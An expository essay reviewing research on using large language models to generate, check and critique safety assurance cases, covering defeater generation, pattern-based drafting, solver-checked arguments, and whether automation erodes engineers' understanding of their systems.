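The group tested AI-EA in two ways. In the first, reviewers assessed 171 defeaters that a model had generated from two industrial cases, the collider case and one for an adaptive cruise control. The collider case has 506 nodes (boxes in the diagram) and the cruise-control case has 317, so both are much larger than the example in this text. Yu and colleagues identify the model as one of OpenAI's GPT series. The results came out in October 2024, so the model is more than two years old and well behind current ones.

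The reviewers gave each part of a defeater 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater from the cruise-control case was that the effectiveness of a "black box" radar and machine-learning system was uncertain. It got 1 for "what" because the uncertainty was vague, and 0 for "where" because it wasn't tied to a particular claim. It got 2 for "why" because it included the reason for the doubt, which was that nobody can predict or prevent the failures of a system whose workings they haven't analysed.

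According to Viger, about 52% of the 171 defeaters gave concrete information in all three parts, and only about 5% could not be fixed, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. Viger reports three reviewers, while Rohlinger and colleagues, who reused the data, describe two. Both could be right if a third person settled disagreements. The two sets of scores often differed on the same defeater, so the 52% depends partly on who was scoring.

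A specific defeater can still be wrong, so the more useful result is how the developers who wrote the cases judged the defeaters. Viger and six co-authors report in the 2024 paper that the developers confirmed 25% of them, about 43 of 171, as reasonable doubts or actual errors in the argument. This is an estimate of precision, which *CoDefeater* did not provide. An engineer using this tool can expect about three suggestions that the developers would not confirm for every one that they would. Since few of the defeaters were nonsense, most of those the developers did not confirm must have been coherent doubts that were mistaken or did not matter.

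I would not lean too hard on the 25%, for two reasons.

The developers were not independent of the method, since Viger, Joyce, Diemert, Chechik and Claudio Menghi co-wrote both the collider case and the 2024 evaluation. This could have raised or lowered the figure, because people who want a tool to work may also dislike being told that their argument has holes. A reasonable doubt also need not be new. When the human team showed the defeaters in its collider case to experts at CERN, the experts confirmed all of them and could add only a handful. If a quarter of the model's collider defeaters were reasonable, there were about two dozen reasonable ones. Many of these may have restated doubts already in the case or found faults in the wording of the argument rather than in the protection system; if not, the CERN experts missed many doubts.

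The second evaluation is more informative about new doubts. Eight practitioners used AI-EA while developing assurance cases, and they added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. About 30% of defeaters came only from the model and about 23% only from the people, so relying on either alone would have missed a substantial number. If both figures are shares of the same total, the remaining 47% came from both, which means the people found 70% and the model 77%. The practitioners found the suggestions clear, easy to review, and especially useful as a sanity check after their own first pass. Critical Systems Labs has since added the feature to Socrates, its tool for writing assurance cases.

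This is better evidence than a replication check because working engineers judged the suggestions on their merits, but the study is small. Adding a doubt to a case takes little effort and doesn't prove that the doubt was important. The reported results include no comparison with engineers who worked without the model, so they can't show whether the eight engineers searched as hard as they would have on their own.

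### Other uses and their errors

The same group has produced a second critical review of the field, *Balancing the Risks and Benefits of Using Large Language Models* (Diemert and six co-authors, 2025). According to Yu and colleagues, it found four common uses in the literature, proposed seven more, and presented a method for weighing the risks and benefits of any one of them. Graydon and Lehman had asked whether anyone had shown that language models help with assurance arguments. Diemert's group thinks the answer will vary by use, which makes sense because a model could make different errors in each.

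| Use | If the model adds something false | If the model leaves something out |
|---|---|---|
| Raising defeaters | Engineers spend time on an empty doubt. | A flaw stays hidden unless the engineers find it themselves. |
| Tracing the effects of a change | Engineers recheck a part that was fine. | An outdated claim or test report stays in the case. |
| Matching evidence to claims | A claim seems to have support that it lacks. | Engineers have to find the evidence themselves. |
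| Drafting an argument | The case contains a false statement. | A hazard goes unanswered. |

The harmless-error argument is about the middle column. Raising defeaters and tracing changes both do well there, but less well in the last column.

The group's other main proposal is to use language models to trace the effects of changes. *Supporting Change Impact Assessment with LLMs* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a short vision paper, outlines a procedure for this. An assurance case must be updated when its system changes, whether through software updates, new regulations or a new operating environment. Cases can have thousands of connected nodes, and a small change to the product may affect distant parts of the argument. In the proposed procedure, an engineer gives the model some background, then describes the change and what the updated case should achieve. The model lists the nodes that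 may be affected, with reasons, and the engineer revises them by hand. Other methods need someone to formalise the case or maintain links between its parts and the design, whereas a language model can work from the meaning of the text.

Suppose the carmaker releases an update that filters the radar signal more heavily, to stop the cruise control from braking for no reason. The update affects C1 because the filter may change how accurately the radar measures the gap. It also affects the test report E1, which describes the radar with the old software, and C2 may need rechecking if the filter delays the signal. A model that listed C1 and C2 but not E1 would leave the case relying on tests of the old software.

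Viger acknowledges that the model might omit a critical node, and says the method should support existing methods, not replace them. But if a model picks out 20 nodes of a 506-node case, an engineer saves much time only by not rereading the other 486, which means relying on the model to have missed nothing. In preliminary tests, models were effective at tightly constrained updates, such as correcting typographical errors or replacing every instance of one argument pattern with another. A change of radar filter is much harder, and the group was still evaluating a wider range of updates when Viger spoke in May 2025.

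Diemert's group weighs such risks with a bow-tie diagram, a familiar tool in hazard analysis. An unwanted event goes in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left make the event less likely, and barriers on the right limit the damage. For AI-EA on the cruise control, the event might be that the team finishes its search for defeaters without finding D1. One cause is that the model never mentions spray, and having the engineers search first is a barrier against that. Another is that the model mentions spray but an engineer skims past it, which a second reader might prevent. The worst consequence is a collision on a wet motorway, and one barrier against it is an independent review of the case before the car goes on sale.

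The exercise makes a team state exactly what it is relying on, but it doesn't show that the barriers work. A team can put "An engineer reviews the output" on the diagram for almost any use of a language model, but it takes experiments to learn whether that review stops one error in ten or nine in ten. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) reached a similar conclusion after applying System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method based on how people and machines control one another, to the use of language models in safety work. They found risks in the tool's behaviour and in its interaction with engineers, and proposed validation practices and training to manage them. They say further empirical research is needed to learn how effective these measures are.

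### When a false doubt does harm

The harmless-error argument assumes that engineers do all the work they would have done without the model and then also read its list. If so, the list can only add to what they find. But the assumption may be wrong, and a simple calculation shows how much that matters.

Take one serious flaw, such as the untested radar. Let $p$ be the chance that engineers working alone miss it, and $q$ the chance that their own search misses it when they know a model is searching too. Let $r$ be the chance that the model raises a flaw the engineers have missed, and $a$ the chance that they recognise its importance when they read it. With the model in use, the flaw survives with probability

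$$q\,(1 - ra).$$

The model makes things worse if this is greater than $p$. Suppose engineers alone miss 20% of serious flaws, the model raises half of the ones they miss, and the engineers take 80% of those seriously. Then $1 - ra$ is 0.6, and the engineers' own miss rate could rise from 20% to 33% before the model did any net harm. These numbers are invented, but in cases like this the approach can still help even if engineers put in somewhat less effort.

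The margin shrinks quickly if the engineers stop reading carefully. If they take only 20% of the model's good suggestions seriously, $1 - ra$ is 0.9, and a rise in their own miss rate from 20% to just over 22% cancels the benefit. A long list of weak defeaters could well have this effect, because with three unendorsed suggestions for every good one, a tired engineer may learn that dismissing a suggestion is usually right. The value of $r$ may also be lowest for the flaws that matter most, because *CoDefeater* found its model weak on defeaters that question an implicit assumption in a claim.

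Viger's group knows about these problems. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Diemert, Viger, Joyce and Chechik for two risks, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny) and the extra work of filtering what the model produces. The practitioners in the user study preferred to search before seeing the model's list, and that order should help keep $q$ close to $p$. It won't help much if engineers rush their own search because they know the model's list will follow.

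How long filtering takes depends on what the bad suggestions look like. If an engineer could dismiss each of the roughly 128 unconfirmed defeaters in two minutes, the whole job would take a little over four hours, far less than the three months that four people spent on the collider case. But 52% of the defeaters were concrete and the developers confirmed only 25%, so at least 27%, or about 46, were concrete but unconfirmed. An engineer would have to investigate those, which at half a day each would take 23 working days.

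Excess caution can be dangerous as well as expensive. Suppose the team believes a false warning that the radar overestimates the gap in light rain, and makes the car brake earlier to compensate. The car may then brake hard on a clear road and be hit from behind. A careful team would analyse the new behaviour before releasing it, but the false warning has still led to a new hazard that the analysis could miss.

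The most direct threat to the argument arises when the model lists no serious doubts. Someone could then add "E4: an automated search found no unresolved defeaters to C1" to the cruise-control case as evidence. This would turn the model's failure to find serious doubts into a claim of safety, which is the kind of output the group set out to avoid. Since the model's answers vary, another run might have produced D1.

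Eliminative argumentation is particularly exposed to this, because its users gain confidence by removing doubts. Suppose the cruise-control team has recorded eight defeaters and resolved six, or 75%. The model then adds twelve weak ones, which the team quickly resolves, bringing the total to 18 out of 20, or 90%. The car is no safer and the same two doubts remain open, but a manager who looks only at the percentage would think the case had become much stronger. False doubts can therefore produce false confidence unless the team excludes the model's defeaters from any such count and judges the case by the doubts that are still open.

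## The case for letting models draft and formal tools check

Viger's group steers language models away from writing claims, because a false claim in an assurance case can pass for a true one. Other researchers let the model write the claims, but use a template to set the argument's structure or a logic program to test its steps, so that a bad draft should fail visibly. If this works, engineers can rely on the template or program instead of having to trust the model. The template or program is much smaller and behaves the same way every time. The three main versions of this idea differ a lot in how much they check.

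### Filling in a proven pattern

The simplest safeguard is an argument pattern, a template with blanks like those SmartGSN uses. Engineers derive patterns from earlier successful cases, so the reasoning has already survived some scrutiny. Sivakumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 background information but no patterns and asked it for safety cases in GSN. They concluded that it could speed up the work but that human oversight was essential.

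Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, worked out how to give a model the pattern as well. GSN patterns are diagrams, so they first rewrote each one as a list of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false of a given box. A small pattern for the cruise control, in a simplified version of their style, might be:

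```
Goal(G1, "{System} is acceptably safe in {Environment}")
Strategy(S1, "Argue over every identified hazard")
Goal(G2, "{Hazard} is controlled")
SupportedBy(G1, S1)
SupportedBy(S1, G2)
HasMultiplicity(S1, G2, 1 or more)
```

The first three lines hold the text of the boxes, with the blanks in curly brackets. The next two connect the boxes, and the last requires at least one copy of G2 beneath S1. Some rules apply to every pattern, such as the rule that only goals can sit directly under a strategy. The model receives the rules, the pattern and a description of the system. It writes "adaptive cruise control" into G1 and then a copy of G2 for each hazard. The hazards should include the car that cuts in from the next lane. The model returns an indented outline, which a separate tool turns into a diagram.

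The method's weakness is that it states the rules only in the prompt and includes no program to reject drafts that break them. Both models in the experiment sometimes left the pattern's markers in the finished case, so a reader couldn't tell which parts were complete. A short script could catch leftover markers, but a draft with too few copies of G2 would be harder to catch, because one copy satisfies "1 or more".

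Something like this happened with BlueROV2, an underwater robot. The human-made case had 24 elements, including three copies of a goal that the pattern allowed to repeat. GPT-4 Turbo wrote only one copy, and its draft had 18 elements. GPT-4o wrote all three and also filled in two branches that the human-made case had left undeveloped, so its draft had 42. In the cruise-control pattern, a draft like GPT-4 Turbo's would deal with one hazard and omit the cut-in. A longer draft like GPT-4o's is not necessarily better, since engineers often leave a branch undeveloped because they have no evidence for it yet.

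### What the drafting scores measured

Odu and colleagues used five systems with published partial assurance cases, one as a worked example and four as tests. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo eight combinations of help, ran each combination five times, and scored the 320 drafts by their similarity to the human-made cases. This is a replication check, with the weaknesses that Graydon and Lehman describe. The table shows GPT-4o's median scores for similarity of meaning, where 1 means identical. The first column comes from a separate run without any help.

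| System | No help | Pattern and rules only | Pattern, rules, example and system information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for drones | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| BlueROV2, underwater robot | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Infusion pump | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Instant-messaging server | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The last column is less impressive when compared with the middle one, where the prompt contained no information about the drone system and GPT-4o still scored 0.85. Some of that score could come from knowledge gained in training, but most of it probably comes from repeating the pattern. The reference case made this easier, because the team had completed its upper part by replacing the word "System" with "ACAS Xu". The infusion pump was a harder test. Its pattern had 21 blanks, against 10 for the drone system, and the score without system information was only 0.27.

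Two members of the team also rated the 40 drafts from the best-performing setup on a scale from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). GPT-4o averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo 3.05, both close to "moderately reasonable". The team call this "remarkable proficiency", but they also say that experts remain indispensable and recommend using the drafts only as a starting point, which fits the ratings better.

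Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, tried the method on a self-driving system. They wrote a 38-element safety case by hand for the component that predicts how nearby cars and pedestrians will move, then had GPT-4o write the case five times. The mean similarity to their own case was 0.82 with full help and 0.21 without. However, the help included documents they had produced while writing their case, so GPT-4o was largely reassembling their work. They also ask whether a model can outperform human experts, but measuring similarity to the experts' own case can't answer that.

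No one who built the system had reviewed the Apollo reference case, and parts of it are odd. The hazard analysis used a single prompt word, "wrongly", so it covered wrong predictions but not late or missing ones. One requirement limits the average error in predicted positions to one millimetre, which seems unachievable for a pedestrian who may turn round at any moment. A draft that repeated these faults would score higher than one that corrected them.

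In *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments*, a thesis at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, Zambou Zambou (2025) changed the model instead of the prompt. He gave Llama-3-8B, a small open model, extra training to write GSN in a fixed XML format that a program can read and display. A much larger Llama model generated the training examples. The small model then drafted cases for three subsystems of a real autonomous vehicle, and the drafts matched the supplied safety analyses well. Zambou Zambou had divided the vehicle into subsystems by hand, calls the testing limited, and warns that bigger projects may reveal inaccuracies.

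All these scores are for models from 2024 or earlier. By August 2026, researchers were using software agents that look up documents before they write. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), for example, applies them to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Current models would probably fill in a pattern much better than GPT-4o did, but a higher similarity score would be no easier to interpret.

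### Passing the claims to a solver

*Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) adds a program that rejects bad steps. An engineer using the tool types in a main claim, and a language model breaks it into subclaims and suggests evidence for each. The engineer edits the result. The model then translates each claim into a formula, and the engineer corrects the formulas too. Finally, a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, tests each step of the argument.

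Write $F_1, \dots, F_n$ for the subclaims and $F$ for the claim above them. The solver looks for a way to satisfy

$$F_1 \wedge F_2 \wedge \dots \wedge F_n \wedge \neg F,$$

which would be a situation where every subclaim is true and the claim above is false. If there is no such situation, the step is valid. Suppose the claim is that a system responds in under 2 seconds, and the subclaims are that processing takes under 1 second and sending the message under 0.5. The solver finds nothing. If the limit for sending is relaxed to 1.5 seconds, it returns a counterexample of 0.9 seconds for processing and 1.4 for sending, 2.3 in total. It makes no difference to this test whether a person or a language model wrote the formulas.

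The main demonstration resembles the cruise control example: an automated warehouse trolley has to stop safely when it meets an obstacle. The language model produced 36 boxes in under two minutes, covering the sensors, the control system and the brakes. It left out the goods on top of the trolley, which can slide off if it brakes too hard, and people had to add them. The solver could not have caught the omission, because the hazard mattered only to the main claim, that the trolley "can stop safely". That claim was too vague to turn into a precise formula, so Chen and colleagues suggest giving claims of this kind a plain true-or-false value, which leaves the solver no content to test.

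Lower down, the solver did find a fault. Its counterexample had the trolley moving at minus 2 metres per second. The engineers removed the fault by adding a condition that the speed must be positive. The fault was a gap in the formulas, not a danger in the warehouse. However, the authors say the tool has also exposed subtle problems in industrial projects.

Trusta's best-known result is that its drafts were 50–80% similar to human-made cases. That figure is from 2023, when ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 broke down claims from 57 published fragments in seven fields, including pacemakers and small satellites. The revised version of *Trusta* by Chen, Deng and Du gives a range of 30–50%. Even this is generous, because they divided each raw score by the score a machine-made paraphrase of the original text would get. The raw averages for the three models were between 25 and 33 out of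 100.

A worse problem is that the similarity score can rise when an edit makes a draft wrong. This happened in one of the paper's examples of how people improved the drafts. The human-made original argued that the goods will not slide because the force on them during braking is below 0.5 newtons and the shelf's friction can supply more than that. The model instead proposed a friction coefficient of at least 0.5, which is more than enough for such gentle braking, and its draft scored 59. A person then changed the text to say that the force during braking is greater than the friction the shelf can supply. The goods would then slide off the shelf, yet this version scored 92.

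A text-similarity score can pass a reversed claim, which undermines the trial in which 60 safety experts, software developers and graduate students used Trusta. Each person rebuilt fragments of existing cases until the text was similar enough to the original, and half of each group had the language model's help. That help cut the time by more than half, and the students who had it came close to the experts who didn't. Trusta's solver would have rejected a reversed claim immediately, because such a claim doesn't support the one above it. That is a good argument for checking drafts with logic instead of text similarity.

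This approach only works if the formulas are right. GPT-3.5 translated 20 of the trolley claims, and the reviewers marked 13 as logically correct and only 8 as usable without changes. For example, the model turned "the maximum acceleration of the trolley is 0.5 m/s²" into an equation that made the acceleration always equal to 0.5. Most of the other failures were general claims near the top of the argument, such as "able to decelerate to a standstill before impact", which has no numbers to translate.

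### A correct calculation for the wrong road

Even a perfect translation leaves a gap. Suppose the car with cruise control is doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) and there is a stationary lorry 40 m ahead. If the brakes respond after a delay of $t$ seconds and then slow the car at $a$ m/s², a car at speed $v$ stops in

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a delay of 0.5 s, the car covers 10 m before it starts to slow down. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs another 25 m, so it stops after 35 m with 5 m to spare. A solver given these figures will find no way for $d$ to reach 40, so the step is valid.

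But 8 m/s² assumes a dry road. If the same car manages only 5 m/s² in the wet, braking alone takes 40 m and the total stopping distance is 50 m, so the car hits the lorry at 10 m/s. The solver correctly verified the arithmetic for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², but the formulas did not include wet roads, which are part of the case's context, K.

A solver can still help an engineer find this problem. If the engineer asks which values of $a$ would make the claim fail, the solver will return anything up to about 6.7 m/s², and the engineer can check the brake test records, E3, against that figure. The engineers could also write the road surface into the formulas and require a braking figure for each surface. The solver would then flag the missing one, but someone first has to know that braking depends on the surface and think to include it.

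### Building a case from a library of theories

Bloomfield and Rushby want to write that kind of knowledge down once and reuse it. In the work Bloomfield describes, a theory is a formal account of how to support a certain type of claim. To take an invented example, a theory of braking might require that a claim about stopping distance be supported by a tested deceleration for every surface in the stated context.

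The engineers first define the kinds of things a theory deals with, how they relate (for instance, that a system meets a requirement), and the steps an argument may take. In one of Bloomfield's examples, a step splits requirements into functional ones, about what the system does, and non-functional ones, about qualities such as speed or reliability. The engineers then describe the actual system and enter the main claim, the evidence and any known defeaters. A logic program called the Synthesis Assistant builds the argument from these. It can generate every case that satisfies a given constraint and pick one by cost or by how hard it is to follow. It can also check for evidence and components that the argument never uses. With the braking theory in its library, such a program should not be able to complete the branch about stopping distance until someone supplied a figure for wet roads.

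The language model only translates ordinary sentences into logic, and the synthesis program builds the argument, so an invented claim can get in only through the translation or the inputs. Instead of doing the work Bloomfield calls "knitting", reviewers would spend their time on whether the theories are valid and apply to the system.

This is the most convincing of the three designs because it has a definite place for the knowledge that the wet-road example lacked. However, somebody has to write the theories. Bloomfield suspects that people will find them hard to understand, and expects that different cases will need different ones. Using a theory outside its range would also repeat the problem of the dry-road figure on a larger scale. For example, a braking theory for ordinary cars would fit the submersible Lotus on land but be useless underwater. The benefits are supposed to grow with the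 size of the case, but that still has to be tested.

### What 285 claims lost in translation

The synthesis program can only use claims that are already in logic, so Bloomfield tested how well a language model could translate claims into logic. Google's Gemini Pro reduced each of 285 real, anonymized safety-case claims to a subject-verb-object triple, then turned the triple back into English. People and software compared the result with the original sentence.

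| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Meaning kept, with minor differences | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

The model preserved simple statements well. Most of what it lost was qualifiers and context, which a three-part format has little room for. It reduced "Socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities" and dropped the clause "necessary to support safe operations" from one claim. Some inputs were headings with no verb, such as "Periodic review", so the model had to invent one. Other changes look fairly harmless, such as shortening "as low as reasonably practicable" to its usual abbreviation, ALARP.

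An error rate of 13% is tolerable if an engineer reads every translation, but far too high otherwise. If each claim independently has a 13% chance of losing its meaning, the chance that all the claims in a 50-claim case keep theirs is only about one in a thousand. Bloomfield recommends identifying incomplete sentences beforehand, forbidding new abbreviations and using a richer format than triples. He concludes that models are useful assistants but not a complete solution, and that people should stay involved.

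The 36 are also only the losses that translating back into English revealed. Translating back is a good way to spot missing words, but it mainly tests whether the English matches the formula, and the formula may already be wrong. Bloomfield's example is the heading "Threat assessment by system architecture", which most naturally means that someone has performed the assessment. If the model wrote "is adequate" into the logic instead, translating back would produce "is adequate", and a reader might accept it as a reasonable way to complete the phrase. The case would then contain a claim that the assessment was adequate, although the original heading meant only that it had taken place.

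Translating a formula back into English can hide an error. In the cruise control example, suppose the model formalises C2 using the true gap instead of the measured one. The right and wrong formulas could both come back as "when the gap gets too short, the software orders enough braking", because "the gap" can mean either distance. The error would then be counted among the 249 good translations. A better check would be to work out what each formula implies in a particular case, such as when the radar reads 45 m but the lorry is 35 m away, and ask an engineer whether that is what the claim meant.

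### What carries over from machine-checked mathematics

Gemini Pro's results date from early 2025, and GPT-3.5's are older. Models have since become far better at writing formal logic, and the clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff produced it in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

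These projects are the best support for letting a model draft and a program check. Nobody needs to trust the agents' reasoning, because a proof checker tests every step and rejects any that are invalid, as it does for proofs written by people. Length is also less of an obstacle than it was when Georges Gonthier's team formalised the odd order theorem, one part of the same classification, which took about six years and was finished in 2012. The parts of an assurance case that are already mathematical should benefit directly, such as a proof that code meets its specification or a calculation of worst-case timing. Formal proof may soon become cheap even for companies that once found it too expensive for their braking software.

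The rest of the case benefits less, partly because people still have to check many of its claims themselves. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. A mathematician can read the formal version of that statement, check a few definitions, and leave the thousands of intermediate steps to the program. If an agent misstates something in those steps, either the proof fails or the error does no harm. In an assurance case, a program can also check the intermediate steps, but the argument rests on a large number of claims about the world, and people have to compare each one with a test report or a measurement. If one of these claims is mistranslated, the proof still passes, but it describes a car slightly different from the real one.

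Unlike a theorem, a claim about the world can also stop being true. Brake pads wear down, and a software update can change how the radar behaves. The formal argument would still pass its check afterwards, and only someone who knew about the change would know to look at it again.

The classification of finite simple groups proves that a list of all such groups is complete, which is possible only because mathematicians have an exact definition of a finite simple group. An assurance case needs a similar proof for its list of hazards, but logic can't provide one because engineers have no exact definition of everything that could go wrong on a motorway. A proof can cover only the hazards they have thought to list.

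## The case that the engineers' own understanding is what matters

Unlike most of the objections so far, one that Robin Bloomfield developed with John Rushby would still apply if a language model could write an assurance case with no errors. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), Bloomfield argues that engineers come to understand their system partly by writing its safety case. A company that automates the writing could end up with a good document and engineers who know less about the system it describes.

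### Two kinds of struggle

Bloomfield distinguishes three types of struggle in producing an assurance case. In Type 1, people produce a good case because they struggled. In Type 2, they produce a good case despite the struggle, and in Type 3, they struggle and the case is still bad. Automating Type 2 struggle saves effort and loses nothing, but automating Type 1 struggle removes the work that taught the engineers how their system behaves.

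C1 is the cruise-control claim that the radar measures the gap to within one metre. Drawing the box and numbering it is Type 2 work. Deciding whether the track tests support the claim is Type 1, because an engineer who does this properly will find out that all the tests took place in dry weather. If a model wrote this part of the case correctly and accounted for spray, the document would be just as good. But if the purchasing department proposed a cheaper radar two years later, an engineer who had done the work would ask how it performs in spray, while one who had only approved a draft might not think to.

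Graydon and Lehman of NASA make a related argument, that thinking is the hard part of assurance and nobody can automate it away. If a model could reason about hazards as well as a good safety engineer, much of their objection would no longer apply. Bloomfield's would still apply, and might even get stronger, since people have less reason to read a draft closely when the drafts are usually right.

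The weak point in Bloomfield's argument is that a team can't easily tell in advance which tasks will improve its understanding. He himself notes that editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments", and that a claim may be hard to formalise because it is complex and needs attention. An engineer copying test conditions into a table may be the first person to notice that every row is marked "dry". Giving dull tasks to a model is therefore riskier than it seems. But Type 3 struggle leaves people with a bad case and no better understanding of the system, and there is no reason to preserve it.

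### What the nuclear regulator asks for

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) already expects a dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for a site, to show in its safety case that it understands the hazards. The fourth principle in ONR's *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023) is that "Dutyholders must demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards". A dutyholder must also be an "intelligent customer" for any safety information that others supply, which seems a sensible standard for a language model's output too.

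Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set a higher standard in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. They say the people who develop, assure and evaluate a critical system need a near-complete understanding of how it works and how its hazards are controlled. One reason is that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between parts that are all working correctly. They include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the loss of Air France flight 447 in a group of accidents, most of which happened this way. No document can list an interaction that nobody anticipated, but people who know the system well have some chance of foreseeing it or responding sensibly when it happens.

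The 2026 draft revision of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* keeps the requirement to demonstrate understanding. It adds that the owner of a safety case should oversee any AI-generated input closely enough to be sure it suits its purpose, and should tell the reader where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. This is reasonable, but if a model could have written a clear, well-argued safety case, the document gives inspectors much weaker evidence than it used to that its authors understood the plant.

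The problem predates language models, and *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) lists outsourcing and the loss of an older generation's expertise among its causes. A company that buys its safety case from consultants has already given up much of the Type 1 struggle. If its own engineers wrote the case with a model's help and challenged the drafts, they could well understand more than they do now.

### Models that provoke thought

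One possible reply to the argument, then, is to use the model as a critic. Bloomfield is open to this. He hypothesizes that searching for defeaters and ways to deal with them builds understanding, and that an automated tool can take part as a colleague. If the model generates a question about spray, an engineer still has to learn the answer from the test report.

Whether AI helps with hazard analysis may depend on whether the engineer or the AI does the analysis first. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an engineer who starts from an AI's analysis tends to stay within its categories and spend most of the time checking what it found instead of looking for what it missed. The engineer may also think of something new but drop it, assuming the AI would have mentioned it. Completing an analysis before asking the AI for gaps should prevent the first two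 effects, but the engineer may still drop new ideas when revising the work. Siddique estimates that checking takes up 60 to 70% of the effort when the AI goes first, but nobody measured this.

The other reply is that automation, such as Bloomfield's synthesis tool, can free reviewers to do work that teaches them more. An engineer would probably learn more about stopping distances from questioning a theory of braking than from checking that 300 boxes link up correctly.

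Bloomfield sees two ways this could disappoint. Checking a theory may demand as much understanding as reviewing the whole case would have done. That would be bad for the budget but would not obviously harm understanding. The second worry seems more serious. Reviewers learn a lot by challenging the authors and one another, and sometimes find things nobody was looking for. A finished argument from a machine might give them less to discuss, and they would have no author to question.

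### Two models look for doubts about one project

Bloomfield tried the critic idea on HARDENS, a US project that used formal methods to build a demonstration protection system for a nuclear reactor. He had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro extract claims from the project's report and list defeaters. He then compared the two lists, sorting the defeaters into those that were the same, those where one was a more specific version of the other, and those that were different.

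ChatGPT and Gemini identified the same main risks, including possible unsoundness in the verification tools, incomplete requirements, compiler errors and incorrect assumptions about hardware and environment. Some matching points differed only in how specific they were. For example, ChatGPT's point was that too much abstraction in model checking might hide real defects, while Gemini's was that a particular model, written in the specification language Cryptol, might leave out timing or hardware failures.

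| Raised by Gemini only | Raised by ChatGPT only |
|---|---|
| How much of the system the verification covered | Limits of equivalence checking |
| Verification of hand-written code | Gaps in traceability |
| Initialisation and corrupted state | Lack of version control |
| Configuration management | Misunderstanding by stakeholders |
| The logic of the assurance case itself | False confidence caused by tools |

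Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, which his slides don't identify, but both found the class it belonged to. In the cruise-control case, the equivalent would be output that warns that the test conditions may not match real driving but doesn't mention that the tests were run in dry weather. That warning is useful to an engineer who knows the project well enough to follow it up, but someone who doesn't might record the test conditions as reviewed without investigating further.

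The exercise covered one project with one judge, used models that are now well out of date, and included no comparison with engineers working alone. It is still interesting as an expert's account of the experience. Bloomfield found that refining the prompts helped clarify the problem, and that differences between the lists exposed different assumptions about scope. He also found the models persuasive and "somewhat addictive", and thought using them could displace actual thinking. Another complaint was that almost anything can count as a defeater, so a tool could fill pages by taking each clause of a safety standard and suggesting that the opposite might be true.

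### How many doubts did both models miss?

With two lists, it is tempting to ask how many doubts are on neither. Bloomfield made a speculative estimate using a method biologists use to count fish. They catch and tag $n_1$ fish, put them back, and later catch $n_2$ fish, of which $m$ have tags. If the second catch is a fair sample, the share of tagged fish in it should equal the share in the whole lake, so

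$$\frac{m}{n_2} = \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Here, ChatGPT's list is the first catch, Gemini's is the second, and $m$ is the number of doubts on both. Software engineers have used a similar method for decades on the defects that different inspectors find. After leaving out the doubts about security and the assurance case itself, Bloomfield estimated about 70 doubts from an overall list of 40. For the 20 biggest, which he called the "fat fish", the estimate was about 30. He described the results as "not meaningful" but thought the approach was promising.

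In an invented example, two models each list 40 doubts, and 23 appear on both lists. $N$ is then 1,600 / 23, or about 70. Together the lists contain 57 different doubts, which leaves about 13 that neither model found.

But the formula works only if the two searches are independent and every doubt is equally easy to find. ChatGPT and Gemini learned from much the same text, so they tend to list the same doubts, which increases $m$ and makes $N$ too low. If the two lists were identical, $m$ would be 40 and the formula would give a total of 40, implying that there were no more doubts to find.

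A less extreme example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 160 doubts are worth raising. Sixty are standard ones that appear in many safety documents, and 100 depend on details of the project. Each model lists 60% of the standard doubts but only 4% of the specific ones, so each list has 36 + 4 = 40 entries. Even if the models pick independently within each group, they will share about 22 doubts, nearly all standard. The formula then gives a total of about 73, less than half the true number. By that estimate, about 15 doubts are missing from both lists. The actual number is 102, and about 92 of those are specific to the project, as D1 is to the cruise control.

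This happened in 1998, when researchers estimated the size of the web from the overlap between search engines. They warned that their figure was a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) reports that a later analysis, which allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, put the total about 2.5 times higher.

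Worthless doubts cause the opposite error. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how mistakes in reading animals' DNA create "ghost" individuals that biologists never catch again, which inflates the population estimate. A silly defeater that only one model would think of inflates the estimate in the same way. If ten entries on each list of 40 were such defeaters, removing them would leave 30 entries on each list and lower the estimate from 70 to 39.

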